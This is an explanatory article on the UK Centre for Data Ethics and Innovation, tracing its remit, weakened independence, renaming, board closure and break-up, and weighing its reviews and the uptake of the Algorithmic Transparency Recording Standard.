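# The UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation: How Critics and Defenders Judge Its Record

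## What the CDEI was set up to do and how its role changed

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was a UK government body that worked on the ethics and governance of data and artificial intelligence (AI). Ministers founded it in 2018 as an advisory centre with a board of outside experts. They changed its main job in 2021, renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA) in February 2024, and divided its teams among other parts of a government department in January 2025. It was always small, with about 33 staff in spring 2024, and never had statutory powers of its own. People who have judged its record disagree about how much it could have achieved within those limits, and much of the disagreement stems from what ministers promised at the start.

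### The 2018 remit

The Conservative Party included a commitment on data ethics in its 2017 manifesto, and the Chancellor promised money for a new centre in that year's Autumn Budget. Learned societies and a parliamentary committee had already called for such a body. In June 2018 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) consulted on a detailed plan, set out in the UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018). It received more than a hundred replies and settled the terms that November in the UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018).

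Ministers gave the centre three functions. The first was to look ahead for risks and opportunities, including by finding gaps in existing regulation. The second was to work out good practice with industry, public services and others, for example through standards and codes of conduct. The third was to advise the government on changes to laws, regulations or guidance. In the 2018 Budget, the government commissioned the centre's first two large projects, which were reviews of online targeting (the use of personal data to decide what each person sees online) and of bias in decisions that organisations make with algorithms.

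The UK government deliberately gave the centre no power to make or enforce rules. It argued that Britain already had a strong network of regulators for the sectors where companies and public bodies use AI, so any new enforcement powers should probably go to them. Most consultation respondents agreed. Roger Taylor, the centre's first chair, defended the arrangement before MPs in February 2019 (Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2019). He said the Financial Conduct Authority was accountable for the financial system whether people or machines made the decisions, and that it would not be sensible to give another regulator responsibility for the machines' part. He thought Britain lacked an organisation that looked across all the sectors and told the government where regulators were weak.

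The words "ethics" and "innovation" in the centre's name caused some unease from the beginning. Businesses that replied to the consultation worried that the plan leaned too far towards ethics, while charities and academics worried that a centre with close links to industry might not challenge bad practice. The UK government answered that the two aims supported each other, because clear ethical guidelines would give companies the confidence to invest. It also told the centre to take account of the UK's attractiveness to investors when giving advice.

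### Legal status, promises and money

In June 2018 the UK government committed to putting the centre on a statutory footing "as soon as possible", and called this critical to the centre's independence and authority. By November its wording was a little more cautious, and it intended to act "at the earliest appropriate opportunity", provided it could get the necessary approvals and find time in Parliament. Until then the centre would be an advisory committee of DCMS, and ministers would use this period to test which functions and powers a permanent body needed.

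These arrangements differ mostly in what ministers can do to a body without asking anyone else. A body has a statutory footing when an Act of Parliament creates it and sets out its powers. Ministers then normally need Parliament's consent to abolish it or change its legal purpose, though they can still have a good deal of influence over it. For example, notes to DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026) describe the position of Ofcom, the communications regulator. The Secretary of State appoints Ofcom's chair and most of its non-executive board members. But the law requires Ofcom to submit an annual report and the Secretary of State to lay it before Parliament, so a minister who found the report awkward could not simply end the practice.

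An arm's-length body is an organisation that carries out public functions at some distance from ministers. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, sorts these bodies in its *Public Bodies Handbook* by how much freedom from ministerial control they need to do their work. Ministers usually set the budget and appoint the leaders, who make the daily decisions. Some arm's-length bodies have a basis in statute, and ministers can close those that don't by an administrative decision. *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's Length Bodies*, the government's guidance for officials, treats new bodies as a last resort and requires the agreement of both Cabinet Office ministers and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury. In 2018 the government mentioned an arm's-length body as one form that a statutory CDEI might take.

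The CDEI became an expert committee, a group of specialists whom ministers appoint to advise them. This form gives a public body the least protection from ministers. In its two-year strategy, the CDEI (2019) said it was "not a separate legal entity" but worked independently of the government. Civil servants from DCMS staffed it. The chair answered to the Secretary of State for the CDEI's performance and had to agree its work programme with them every year. Ministers could rewrite its purpose, stop its reports or close it without a vote in Parliament.

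When the Conservative MP Vicky Ford asked what a statutory footing would change, Taylor told the Science and Technology Committee that it would not make "the blindest bit of difference", because the board would act independently anyway. He agreed that it was right to secure an advisory body's independence in law, and he hoped ministers would turn to the question early in 2020. Until there was a statute, he said, the board's independence depended on how its members behaved. That is a fair description of an expert committee, but it also means that little of this independence would remain if ministers chose different members or gave the board a different purpose.

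Darren Jones, a Labour MP who had tried and failed to give the centre a statutory footing through the Data Protection Bill, asked what Taylor could do if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to cooperate. Taylor replied that he could only tell people it had refused. He thought the natural first step would be to ask for a power to request information, and perhaps later for a duty on regulators to respond to recommendations, but he wanted to test the voluntary approach before asking for either.

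Ministers made two further promises in 2018 and strengthened both between June and November. They first offered to respond to the centre's recommendations once a year, then promised to reply to each substantive recommendation within six months. They also promised that the centre would write an annual report on its recommendations and progress, which the Secretary of State would lay before Parliament. The CDEI wrote in its strategy that the government was "bound to consider and respond publicly" to its advice. That obligation came from the government's own published commitment rather than an Act, and the centre had no remedy if a reply came late or never came.

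The centre's budget was small for such a wide remit. Taylor told the Science and Technology Committee that it had £2.5 million for the first twelve months. Committee member Bill Grant put the total at £9 million over three years, up to 2020–21, and Taylor did not dispute it. Taylor said that even in its existing form the centre would need more than this to cover the issues the public could reasonably expect it to. He ruled out any large effort to raise public awareness, and warned MPs that the centre could not send out "a hit team" if a regulator rang with an AI problem. The budget came through DCMS. The £2.5 million was not tied to particular projects, but Taylor said the board would be nervous if future funding became too tightly tied to them.

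### The statement of September 2021

Ministers settled the question of the centre's status two and a half years later, but not in the way they had promised. On 10 September 2021, John Whittingdale, the minister of state for media and data, told Parliament in a written statement, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), that the centre's new primary role would be "operationalising government's data and AI policy", or putting it into practice. The centre would work with partner organisations to deliver, test and refine ways of governing data and AI, and remove barriers to responsible innovation. It was already running pilots in local government, transport, online safety, recruitment and social care.

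Whittingdale justified the change by citing the centre's first two years of work, a "robust internal review", and the public consultation on the National Data Strategy, the government's plan for the use of data across the economy. He concluded that organisations needed more active support to innovate responsibly, but did not describe the review's findings. There is a reasonable case for the change, because many bodies had published principles for ethical AI by 2021, and an office that helped a council or an employer apply them could be more useful than one that wrote another report. Taylor had made a similar point in 2019, when he told MPs that others had done much of the work on principles and that the centre's task was to find out what they meant in practice.

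But the statement also changed whose priorities the centre served. Under the 2018 terms it was supposed to give advice that was "independent, impartial, proportionate and evidence-based". Whittingdale wanted it to concentrate on "current government priorities". "Given these new objectives and activities", he wrote, its status as an expert committee was "adequate", and the government was not planning a statutory footing "at this time". This reasoning is consistent as far as it goes, since an office that carries out ministers' policy needs less protection from them than an adviser who may have to criticise them. But it leaves out the government's 2018 argument that a statute was the most effective way to secure the centre's credibility, accountability and effectiveness over the long term. The government left open the possibility of a statute later, but the centre never got one.

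The government also dropped the centre's annual report to Parliament. Whittingdale said that the centre would no longer have to report separately from DCMS, and that Parliament could scrutinise it like any other part of the department's work. MPs could still question ministers about the centre, but they lost a regular list of its recommendations and progress, which anyone could have used to check whether the government had acted on its advice. Whittingdale did not mention the government's promise to reply to recommendations within six months.

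On the same day, Whittingdale named a new advisory board, which included several members of the old one, and made the deputy chair, Edwina Dunn, its interim chair. The CDEI's *Advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021) sets out the board's terms of reference, which the Secretary of State approved. Under these terms, the board was the "expert committee" and its task was to support the centre's objectives, whereas in 2019 the board had been accountable for the centre's work and recommendations. The new board lasted until September 2023.

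### A new department, a new name and the break-up

In February 2023 the government formed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) from parts of DCMS and of the business department (DSIT, 2026). The CDEI moved there later. In *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, a reply to a parliamentary question about staff, the DSIT minister Ian Murray (2025) said that the CDEI still belonged to DCMS at the end of the 2022–23 financial year, so he gave no staff numbers for that year.

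A year later, on 6 February 2024, the centre took its new name. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2024) said the name reflected its mission more accurately, because its role was to develop "tools and techniques that enable responsible adoption of AI" in business and the public sector. It also called itself a directorate, the ordinary term for a division of a government department. In October 2025 Murray (2025), giving the government's position in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, told Parliament that the renaming had not changed the centre's remit, although its functions had evolved since 2018. That account fits the sequence of events, since the centre had already turned from advice to delivery in 2021.

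In early March 2024, the minister Julia Lopez (2024) reported in *Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* that the unit had 31 staff in post and was recruiting for eight more positions. At the end of that month, which was also the end of the 2023–24 financial year, it had about 32.9 full-time equivalent staff by Murray's figures, a measure that counts part-time workers as fractions.

The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit announced its closure on 22 January 2025 in a short blog post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Staff who dealt with the public sector, including those who worked on algorithmic transparency, joined an enlarged Government Digital Service (GDS), the part of DSIT that ran the government's digital services. Those who worked on AI assurance, meaning the testing and auditing of AI systems, went to a new AI Opportunities Unit. The team that studied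 public attitudes joined DSIT's Digital Inclusion team. The unit explained that the moves would bring specialists closer to the people driving AI adoption.

It is hard to establish how much of the unit survives in GDS because Murray gave Parliament two different accounts on consecutive days. On 20 October 2025, Murray (2025), in *Innovation*, repeated the blog post's list almost word for word, saying that the public-sector work, including algorithmic transparency, had "joined the expanded Government Digital Service". On 21 October, in the answer about staff, he wrote that the unit "does not sit within the Government Digital Service", that there was "no direct equivalence" between its functions and those of GDS, and that its functions had gone into "other DSIT policy teams".

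The two answers could both be true. The unit as a whole did not move into GDS, but some of its people did, and GDS may have mixed their work with other work so thoroughly that nobody could count them separately. Even so, a reader who saw only the 21 October answer would probably conclude that GDS had inherited nothing. The 20 October account is safer to rely on because it matches what the unit published when the teams moved. The MP had asked how many people now did equivalent work in GDS and elsewhere in DSIT, and Murray gave no number for either.

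The teams had to move again after a new prime minister abolished DSIT in July 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), GDS moved into an enlarged culture department, while AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, the government's centre for research on the risks of advanced AI, moved to the Cabinet Office. The culture department also took over digital inclusion and, as Claire Penketh pointed out in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, went back to its 2017 to 2023 name, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

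## The case that the CDEI lacked power and independence

A standards watchdog, members of the House of Lords, a group of academics and several former insiders all argued, in some form, that ministers had promised a CDEI that could tell them unwelcome things, but then kept one they could ignore or redirect. Most critics of the CDEI's position had few objections to the quality of its work.

### What the standards committee and the Lords asked for

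The Committee on Standards in Public Life (2020), which advises the prime minister on ethical standards in public office, reported on the use of AI in public services in February 2020. It concluded that Britain did not need a new AI regulator, but that every existing regulator would have to adapt. It recommended a "regulatory assurance body" to find gaps in regulation and advise regulators and the government, and it endorsed the government's plan to give the CDEI this job. According to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*, the committee doubted that regulators could cope with AI without guidance from a central body, and it supported a statutory footing to safeguard the centre's independence. It also found the CDEI's functions unclear, so it asked ministers to settle the centre's purpose quickly and then put it into law.

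That order was sensible, since Parliament can't easily write powers for a body whose job is undefined, but it also gave ministers a reason to wait. They replied fifteen months later, in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021), and neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. The government said it had consulted on the centre's future functions and on whether a statute would help the centre carry them out. Although the reply was published on 19 May 2021, it said ministers would receive advice on both questions in April 2021.

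DCMS pointed to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, set up by the competition, data protection and communications regulators, as a way to find regulatory gaps. It also mentioned a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations, in which the data protection regulator would chair a sub-group on gaps and the CDEI would be one of several members. This dealt with part of the recommendation. However, the forum was mainly for digital markets, while the committee was worried about public services such as policing. These arrangements also left regulators to look for gaps in their own coverage, although the committee had wanted an outside adviser to do it.

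In October 2020, the House of Lords Liaison Committee took evidence on what had come of an earlier Lords report on AI. In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), Carly Kind, then director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, said there had been "less progress than ideal" towards the government's ambition to lead the world in the safe and ethical use of AI. She said she had heard much more about that ambition a year earlier, but acknowledged that the pandemic might explain the change. She cited Canada as a better example because it had required public bodies to assess an algorithm's impact before buying or using it.

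Kind was criticising the government, not the CDEI, whose chair, Roger Taylor, was giving evidence beside her. Later that morning the digital minister, Caroline Dinenage, told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that the government took the ethical handling of data and AI "incredibly seriously". When a peer asked whether a framework for ethical AI should have a statutory footing, she said existing legal instruments were sufficient for now. Their exchange was not about the CDEI's own legal status.

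The committee published its report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, that December. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the original Lords inquiry, later told the House that the report had urged the government to put the CDEI on a statutory footing (Hansard, 2022). The numbered recommendations did not include this, but called for the CDEI to write national standards for the ethical development and use of AI and to help train regulators.

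Ministers made no commitment on the standards either. In the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they wrote twice, in identical words, that they were considering the centre's future functions. The law firm Slaughter and May titled its note on the reply *UK government non-committal on select committee's recommendations regarding AI*. The government later funded an AI Standards Hub to help British organisations develop and adopt technical standards, but chose the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to lead it.

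By the time the Lords debated the report in May 2022, Whittingdale had already announced that the government was not planning a statute. Clement-Jones repeated the committee's request. Lord Parkinson, replying for the government, praised the centre's work on public attitudes, AI assurance and ethical principles for defence, but said nothing about its status. Lord Evans, who chaired the standards committee, welcomed the CDEI's plan for AI assurance but did not raise the statutory footing that his committee had endorsed. Ministers were therefore under less pressure by then than a list of recommendations might suggest.

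### Where the assurance role went

The Committee on Standards in Public Life returned to the subject in 2023. In July Evans (2023) wrote to the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, to ask for an update on the CDEI's future functions, more than three years after his committee had asked ministers to clarify them. In August the committee told a Lords inquiry into large language models that these functions were still unclear. It noted that the centre's official description no longer mentioned finding areas that needed guidelines or regulation. The committee thought this might leave "a significant gap in the regulatory landscape", because it believed most regulators lacked the expertise and resources to deal with generative AI.

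DSIT made clear in February 2024 that the regulatory assurance role sat with "other central functions" of government (*Department for Science, Innovation & Technology input to the Committee on Standards*, 2024). It meant a departmental team that monitored AI risks, a steering committee of officials and regulators, new guidance for regulators, and a review of gaps in their powers. The renamed centre would still help regulators in some ways, for example through a competition to find new ways to reduce bias in AI systems.

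The government could therefore say that it had accepted the substance of the recommendation and given the work to somebody else. That is a fair reply on the need for central advice, but it doesn't meet the committee's wish for an independent adviser. The teams that DSIT listed worked inside or alongside the department whose ministers set AI policy, and nobody had proposed to protect them from those ministers. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, an update on its 2020 report, recorded the answer without objecting and described the government's broad approach as aligned with the committee's recommendations. But the committee also said that it was not assessing the policy framework, so it would be wrong to read the update as approval.

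It is hard to say how much the delay hurt regulators. The committee had written to 49 of them in July 2023, and 25 replied. Almost all of those 25 were reviewing or adapting their practices for AI as far as their remits allowed, and only three had made no changes. One of the three, the Office of Rail and Road, said it lacked in-house skills and "wider government contacts to leverage support from". The committee had wanted the CDEI to give this kind of help. This is only one regulator's complaint, but the 24 that did not reply may well have been less prepared than those that did.

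### A centre that depended on willing partners

*Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, May 2023) gives the fullest academic version of the criticism. The paper, by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Bologna, uses the CDEI as one of three examples of the government weakening its checks on technology in the name of innovation. The other two are a bill to reduce the independence of the data protection regulator and the long delay in giving legal powers to a new unit for regulating large technology companies.

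Critics began with the promises made in 2018, which they thought had lapsed when ministers changed the centre's role in 2021. The loss of the government's duty to reply to the centre's advice was, in their view, particularly bad for transparency, because it would have forced ministers to explain the direction of their AI policy and defend its details.

Roberts and colleagues then considered the centre's new partnerships. The CDEI took on projects where a public body wanted its help, so it depended on demand from the bodies it advised. This gave it a reason to avoid recommendations its partners would dislike, even ethically necessary ones, since a disappointed partner could take its next project elsewhere. Partners could also ignore unwelcome advice with almost no consequences, because the arrangement was voluntary and outsiders saw little of it. Roberts and colleagues conceded that the new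 role might let the CDEI influence more government projects, and elsewhere in the article they praised its work on AI assurance.

This is a good account of the incentives, but it gives no example of advice that the CDEI had softened to please a partner. Nor did the former insiders who spoke to the press later that year, although some did so anonymously and had little reason to protect ministers. The lack of examples is only weak evidence in the centre's favour, because advice that staff soften in private doesn't normally leave a public trace. An outsider would need to compare early drafts with the centre's final advice to its partners, and the partnerships produced few documents that would allow this comparison.

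There is also little evidence that the CDEI defied ministers. Taylor told the Lords in October 2020 that the centre had identified a gap in the regulation of social media and that the law needed to change. But ministers were already preparing a law on online harms, so they had little reason to object. Taylor also said this before the centre's role changed. The centre's review of bias in algorithmic decisions made recommendations to the government itself. Ministers had promised in 2018 to respond to such recommendations within six months, but in February 2021 DCMS said only that it would respond "in due course".

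There is better evidence for the claim that the government could ignore the centre. A former board member complained in 2023 that central government had made little use of the CDEI's standard for algorithmic transparency, and that ministers had failed to promote it in their AI White Paper that March. Ministers announced in February 2024 that they would require departments to use the standard, but the centre had no way to make them act sooner.

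The argument also makes the 2021 change look sharper than it was. The centre had always depended on ministers for its work programme and money, so it already had a reason to please them. In 2021 it lost the expectation that it would publish advice on subjects where no department had asked for help, and that somebody would have to respond to that advice.

### The end of the advisory board

The advisory board was the part of the CDEI most independent of ministers, although ministers appointed its members. The government closed the board on 9 September 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*. It made no public announcement and updated the board's web page without alerting subscribers. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* revealed the closure later that month.

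Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge and the board's interim chair, told The Record that he had "strong suspicions" about the decision and that "there was no conversation with me" before it. The article gives no details of his suspicions.

Another former member, who asked not to be named, had assumed that the board would continue. Around August, officials told members at short notice that they would close the board and instead consult individual experts from a pool when a project needed advice. The former member said that the board's appointments had gone through the standard public process, and that its range of backgrounds "helped give the CDEI its independence".

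The third person, a former senior official at the centre who was also unnamed, complained that ministers lacked interest. "They weren't invested in what we were doing", the official said, adding that the Office for AI, another government unit, was struggling in the same way. By then the CDEI had served under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. The official also recalled that people at the centre had assumed at the start that it would eventually get a statutory footing or become an arm's-length body. Computer Weekly attributed these remarks to a former board member, which makes the board sound more hostile to ministers than its members' own words do.

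DSIT replied that it had appointed the board for a fixed term and was now drawing on "a broader group of expertise from across the Department", including former members. Whittingdale had named the board on 10 September 2021, exactly two years before it closed, which supports the claim of a fixed term and suggests that the word "sacks" in The Record's headline is probably too strong. But ministers could still have renewed the term. The unnamed member told Computer Weekly that there was "certainly an option for the board to continue", and the only reason DSIT gave for deciding against this was that the centre's work was evolving.

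The wider pool is a weaker answer. It could well give officials better technical advice on a particular project, since no small board can cover every use of AI. But officials choose whom in the pool to consult and what to ask. A standing board meets even when officials have no question for it, and its members can object to a project that nobody asked them about. According to the unnamed member, this board also kept minutes, so its closure removed one of the few records where an outsider might have looked for signs that the centre was holding back.

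None of this testimony suggests bad relations inside the centre. The same member told Computer Weekly that CDEI staff had always taken account of the board's advice. On 26 September several former members, including Lawrence, published reflections on their time there, and one of them, Mimi Zou, wrote that she had no doubt the CDEI would remain a leading actor in its field. Public farewells tend to be polite and anonymous sources often have a grievance, but both groups thought the work was worth doing, and the critics among them blamed the government for what had gone wrong.

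### Would a statute have brought influence?

If ministers had simply lost interest, as the former official believed, an Act of Parliament might not have revived their interest. Kind noticed the change of tone in October 2020, when the promise of a statute still stood. Taylor told MPs in 2019 that a statute would not change how the board behaved.

A statute would have made it harder for ministers to change the CDEI without a public argument. They changed its purpose with a written statement and closed its board by editing a web page. The data protection regulator, which Roberts and colleagues discussed alongside the CDEI, was independent by law. When ministers wanted to approve its codes of practice and give it a duty to consider innovation, they had to consult and bring a bill to Parliament. Most people who answered the consultation opposed both changes, but the government went ahead with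 the bill.

The National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of confidential health and care information in England, offers a rough comparison with the CDEI because the post existed for four years before Parliament put it into law. Dame Fiona Caldicott held it without statutory powers from November 2014. In 2015 the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, asked her to review data security and patients' right to opt out of sharing their records. She made 20 recommendations in July 2016, and the government accepted them the following year. After the review, NHS England closed care.data, its troubled scheme for sharing patient records, and the health service launched a national opt-out in May 2018. Parliament did not pass the Act giving the post formal powers to advise until December 2018.

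Caldicott's best-known successes therefore came before the statute, and she owed them partly to a minister who had asked for her advice. The Act seems to have mattered more for the survival of the post. She died in February 2021, and the Health Secretary appointed a successor the next month. The CDEI, by contrast, had an interim chair both when its second board began work in 2021 and when that board closed.

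The guardian's example suggests that critics were asking for two different protections, though one post in one sector, with a much narrower remit than the CDEI's, can't settle the question. An Act that only established the CDEI would probably have kept it from disappearing in a departmental reorganisation. To give its advice more weight, Parliament would also have had to require ministers to reply by a deadline, and they could still have disagreed.

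## The case for its practical work, and how far that work was taken up

The CDEI's defenders judge it mostly by what it helped other organisations do. Roger Taylor made this case on 30 June 2021, in the week he finished as chair. In *Reflections from Roger Taylor* (Taylor, 2021), he advised the incoming board that "the delivery is the policy", meaning that a policy to encourage data trusts, for example, was worth little until somebody had set one up and made it work.

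He also thought that good governance would help companies sell AI. AI is more like a drug than a bicycle, he wrote, because a buyer can find out whether a bicycle works by riding it, but nobody can judge a drug without hard data. If companies produced their evidence to agreed standards, the market would reward useful products over "snake oil". The CDEI's work on AI assurance depends on this argument.

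Taylor admitted, however, that in one sense "we have lost ground". In 2019 the UK had wanted to lead the world's debate about managing AI, but since then the EU had led growing support for new AI laws and regulators. He still preferred to leave AI to each sector's regulators, but said Britain had to do much more to show that this worked. He also complained of limited coordination across government. In the CDEI's surveys, only 8 per cent of people thought the government's use of data about them benefited them directly. Taylor blamed this partly on the government's tendency to use data for contentious work such as predictive policing, and suggested using it for more everyday help, such as finding people jobs or training.

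This was an insider's view. Taylor's advice closely matched the role that ministers announced ten weeks later, and the Secretary of State, Oliver Dowden, thanked him for helping to define it. The four former board members quoted in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023) were insiders too, and the centre published their tributes on its own blog. Neil Lawrence praised its "pragmatic policy interventions". Marion Oswald, a law professor, picked out the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template in which public bodies publish how they use algorithmic tools. She said it "deserves to be more widely known and adopted", which was also an admission that few public bodies were using it.

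The centre made larger claims for itself in its *Two year review* (2021). It said it had grown from 3 staff to 46 and almost doubled its annual budget to £4.5 million. It also said it had supported a trustworthy launch of the NHS contact-tracing app, which more than 20 million people downloaded and which researchers credited with averting almost 600,000 infections. But nobody can say how many of those people would have downloaded the app without the centre's advice. Its two big reviews, the ATRS, and its work on assurance left more evidence to check.

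### The two reviews of 2020

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Online targeting* (February 2020) recommended that the government's planned online harms regulator oversee the systems that decide what people see. The regulator would write a code of practice, demand information from platforms and send in independent experts to audit them, and it would have a duty to protect free expression and privacy. The CDEI did not want to ban any kind of targeting, but it wanted the rules to cover advertising as well as ordinary posts. It also wanted researchers to get secure access to platforms' data, and platforms to keep public archives of political adverts, adverts for jobs, credit and housing, and adverts for age-restricted products.

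Dowden gave the government's account of both reviews in July 2021, in a farewell letter to Taylor with two appendices. The letter came 17 months after the targeting review, although ministers had promised to answer recommendations within six months. In the UK government's *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021), he wrote that the CDEI's work had "helped to significantly inform online safety policy development".

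The draft Online Safety Bill contained much of what the CDEI had asked for. The UK government's *Appendix B* (2021) explains that companies would have to assess the risks from their algorithms, and that Ofcom would be able to demand information and commission reports from outside specialists. Ofcom's codes would deal with companies' systems and processes, as the CDEI had recommended. But the government left advertising out of the bill and did not promise a code on targeting. It asked Ofcom only to study researchers' access to data, and it encouraged platforms to publish advertising data but did not require advertising archives.

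Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. Ministers had added duties on fraudulent adverts to it, but most advertising remained outside the Act. Ministers gained a power to make regulations on researchers' access to platforms' data only in 2025, through the Data (Use and Access) Act. The Elections Act 2022 required campaigners to put their names on digital material, but the CDEI had also wanted voters to be able to see when an advert had been targeted at them.

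It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. The government had proposed an online harms regulator in April 2019, ten months before the review came out, and it said the CDEI's evidence had informed policy work "taking place in parallel". The CDEI claimed only that the draft bill had adopted "the spirit" of its recommendations. It probably strengthened the case for regulating recommendation systems within a law that was already on its way. It had less success where it asked for more than ministers were already planning, as with the advertising archives.

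The review of bias, published in November 2020, covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. In its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), the CDEI found that algorithms could certainly produce biased decisions, but that it was much less clear whether they were more biased than the people who had made those decisions before. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *An overview of the CDEI's review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) lists three main recommendations:

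- Organisations should use data to find and reduce bias.
- The government should issue guidance on how the Equality Act applies to algorithms.
- The government should place a mandatory transparency obligation on public bodies whose algorithms affect significant decisions about individuals.

One of the review's three independent advisers wrote in the Institute for the Future of Work's *Reviewing bias is welcome* (2020) that the review "does not go far enough". The adviser blamed the terms of reference, which relied on the word "bias", a term people mostly associate with individual prejudice.

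The government's response was weaker here than on targeting. The UK government's *Appendix A* (2021) cited guidance that the Equality and Human Rights Commission was writing on AI and the equality duty of public bodies. The Committee on Standards in Public Life later recorded that the commission had published this guidance, but it was for organisations with public functions, and two of the review's four sectors were mostly private. The CDEI had asked for national guidance to help councils buy or build decision-making tools, but the Department for Education commissioned it to write guidance on one service, children's social care. The CDEI had also asked for a mandatory duty of transparency, and the government offered a pilot instead.

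### The transparency standard

The pilot became the ATRS, which the government launched in November 2021. The CDEI developed it with the Central Digital and Data Office, then part of the Cabinet Office, so the two should share the credit. According to the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*, a record has two tiers. The first is a short description of what a tool does and why the public body uses it. The second covers the technical details, the data, the risks and what the body has done about them, and how it bought the tool. Members of the public told researchers that they might not look for this information themselves but wanted specialists to be able to check it for them.

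Few public bodies volunteered to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In May 2022 Lord Clement-Jones complained to the Lords that there seemed to be no way to make central or local government comply (Hansard). Public bodies had published only seven records by March 2024, according to the Public Law Project's *The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the need for a statutory duty* (2024), a letter from campaigners, unions and academics. Neither the Home Office nor the Department for Work and Pensions had ever submitted one. The signatories welcomed the government's announcement in February that it would require all departments to use the standard, but they wanted Parliament to put the duty into the data protection bill it was considering. That bill fell when the prime minister called an election in May.

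The requirement still made a large difference. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* put the total at 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. That leaves about six from the two and a half years before, close to the campaigners' count. By spring 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, which is undated but appears to be newer, counts 136 records from 73 public bodies. The Department for Work and Pensions now has six, the joint highest number of any body on that list.

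This is the best evidence that the CDEI gave good advice in 2020 and that ministers lost time by choosing a voluntary pilot. Some of the growth had other causes, since 10 of the records published in early 2025 came from councils and devolved administrations, which the requirement does not cover. Officials also had to chase departments. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who worked on the rollout, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their ATRS records".

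MPs on the Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow start in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), published that March. They concluded that slow progress on transparency was jeopardising public trust and asked DSIT to report on departments' compliance within six months, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The committee counted 33 records, according to CADE's *UK government's AI ambitions face critical gaps, warns public accounts committee*. That count was probably a little out of date, because Think Digital Partners' *Lifting the veil* (2025) gave a figure of 55 less than two weeks later. DSIT's most senior official wrote to the committee about its recommendations in November 2025, almost eight months after the report (UK Parliament's *Use of AI in Government* (2024)).

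### What the counts leave out

The government did not publish detailed rules on who had to comply until December 2024, ten months after it announced the requirement. Its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments to publish a record for any tool, in use or being piloted, that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. This covers an algorithm that scores people's eligibility for benefits and a chatbot on a government website, but not a civil servant's use of an AI assistant to summarise a meeting.

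Whether the standard applies can depend on how a department uses the software. A department that uses a tool to turn old handwritten documents into text for an archive can ignore the standard. If it uses the same tool on application forms, it probably can't, because the tool might misread some people's handwriting and spoil their applications.

The requirement covers government departments and those arm's-length bodies that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. In November 2025 the minister Ian Murray overstated its scope when he said that "all government departments and arm's-length bodies" had to comply (Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025)). It does not cover English councils or police forces, even though local government and policing were the two public sectors the CDEI examined in its review of bias. In 2020 the CDEI had called for a duty on the whole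 public sector.

Departments can also withhold anything they could refuse to release under the Freedom of Information Act, such as details that would help people cheat a fraud-detection system. In such cases they should usually publish a less detailed record, but they publish nothing if the government would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists. The government expects this to be rare, but outsiders have no way to check. The policy mentions no penalties for departments that fail to publish.

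The largest gap is that nobody knows how many tools are in use, so the share covered by the 136 records is unknown. Computer Weekly noted that the government had hundreds of AI-related contracts, but one contract might cover several tools in scope or none. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the standard, said that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every in-scope tool they had identified as of March that year. GDS overstated the coverage when it said this gave "a full picture" of central government, because departments drew up the lists themselves and the target left out arm's-length bodies and any tool identified after March.

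The totals also count every tool equally. The Met Office's record of the supercomputer it uses for weather forecasts counts as much as the record of a tool that helps inspectors decide which MOT garages to visit. To find out whether the standard has exposed the most consequential systems, a reader would have to go through the records one by one.

There is even less evidence on whether the records build trust, which was one of the main reasons for having them. The Government Digital Service (GDS) said that in March 2026 it had "analysed published records" to see how well they increased public understanding and trust, but it described no sample or method and gave no results. GDS could not have measured trust from the records alone. It would have had to survey people who had read some and compare their answers with those of people who hadn't.

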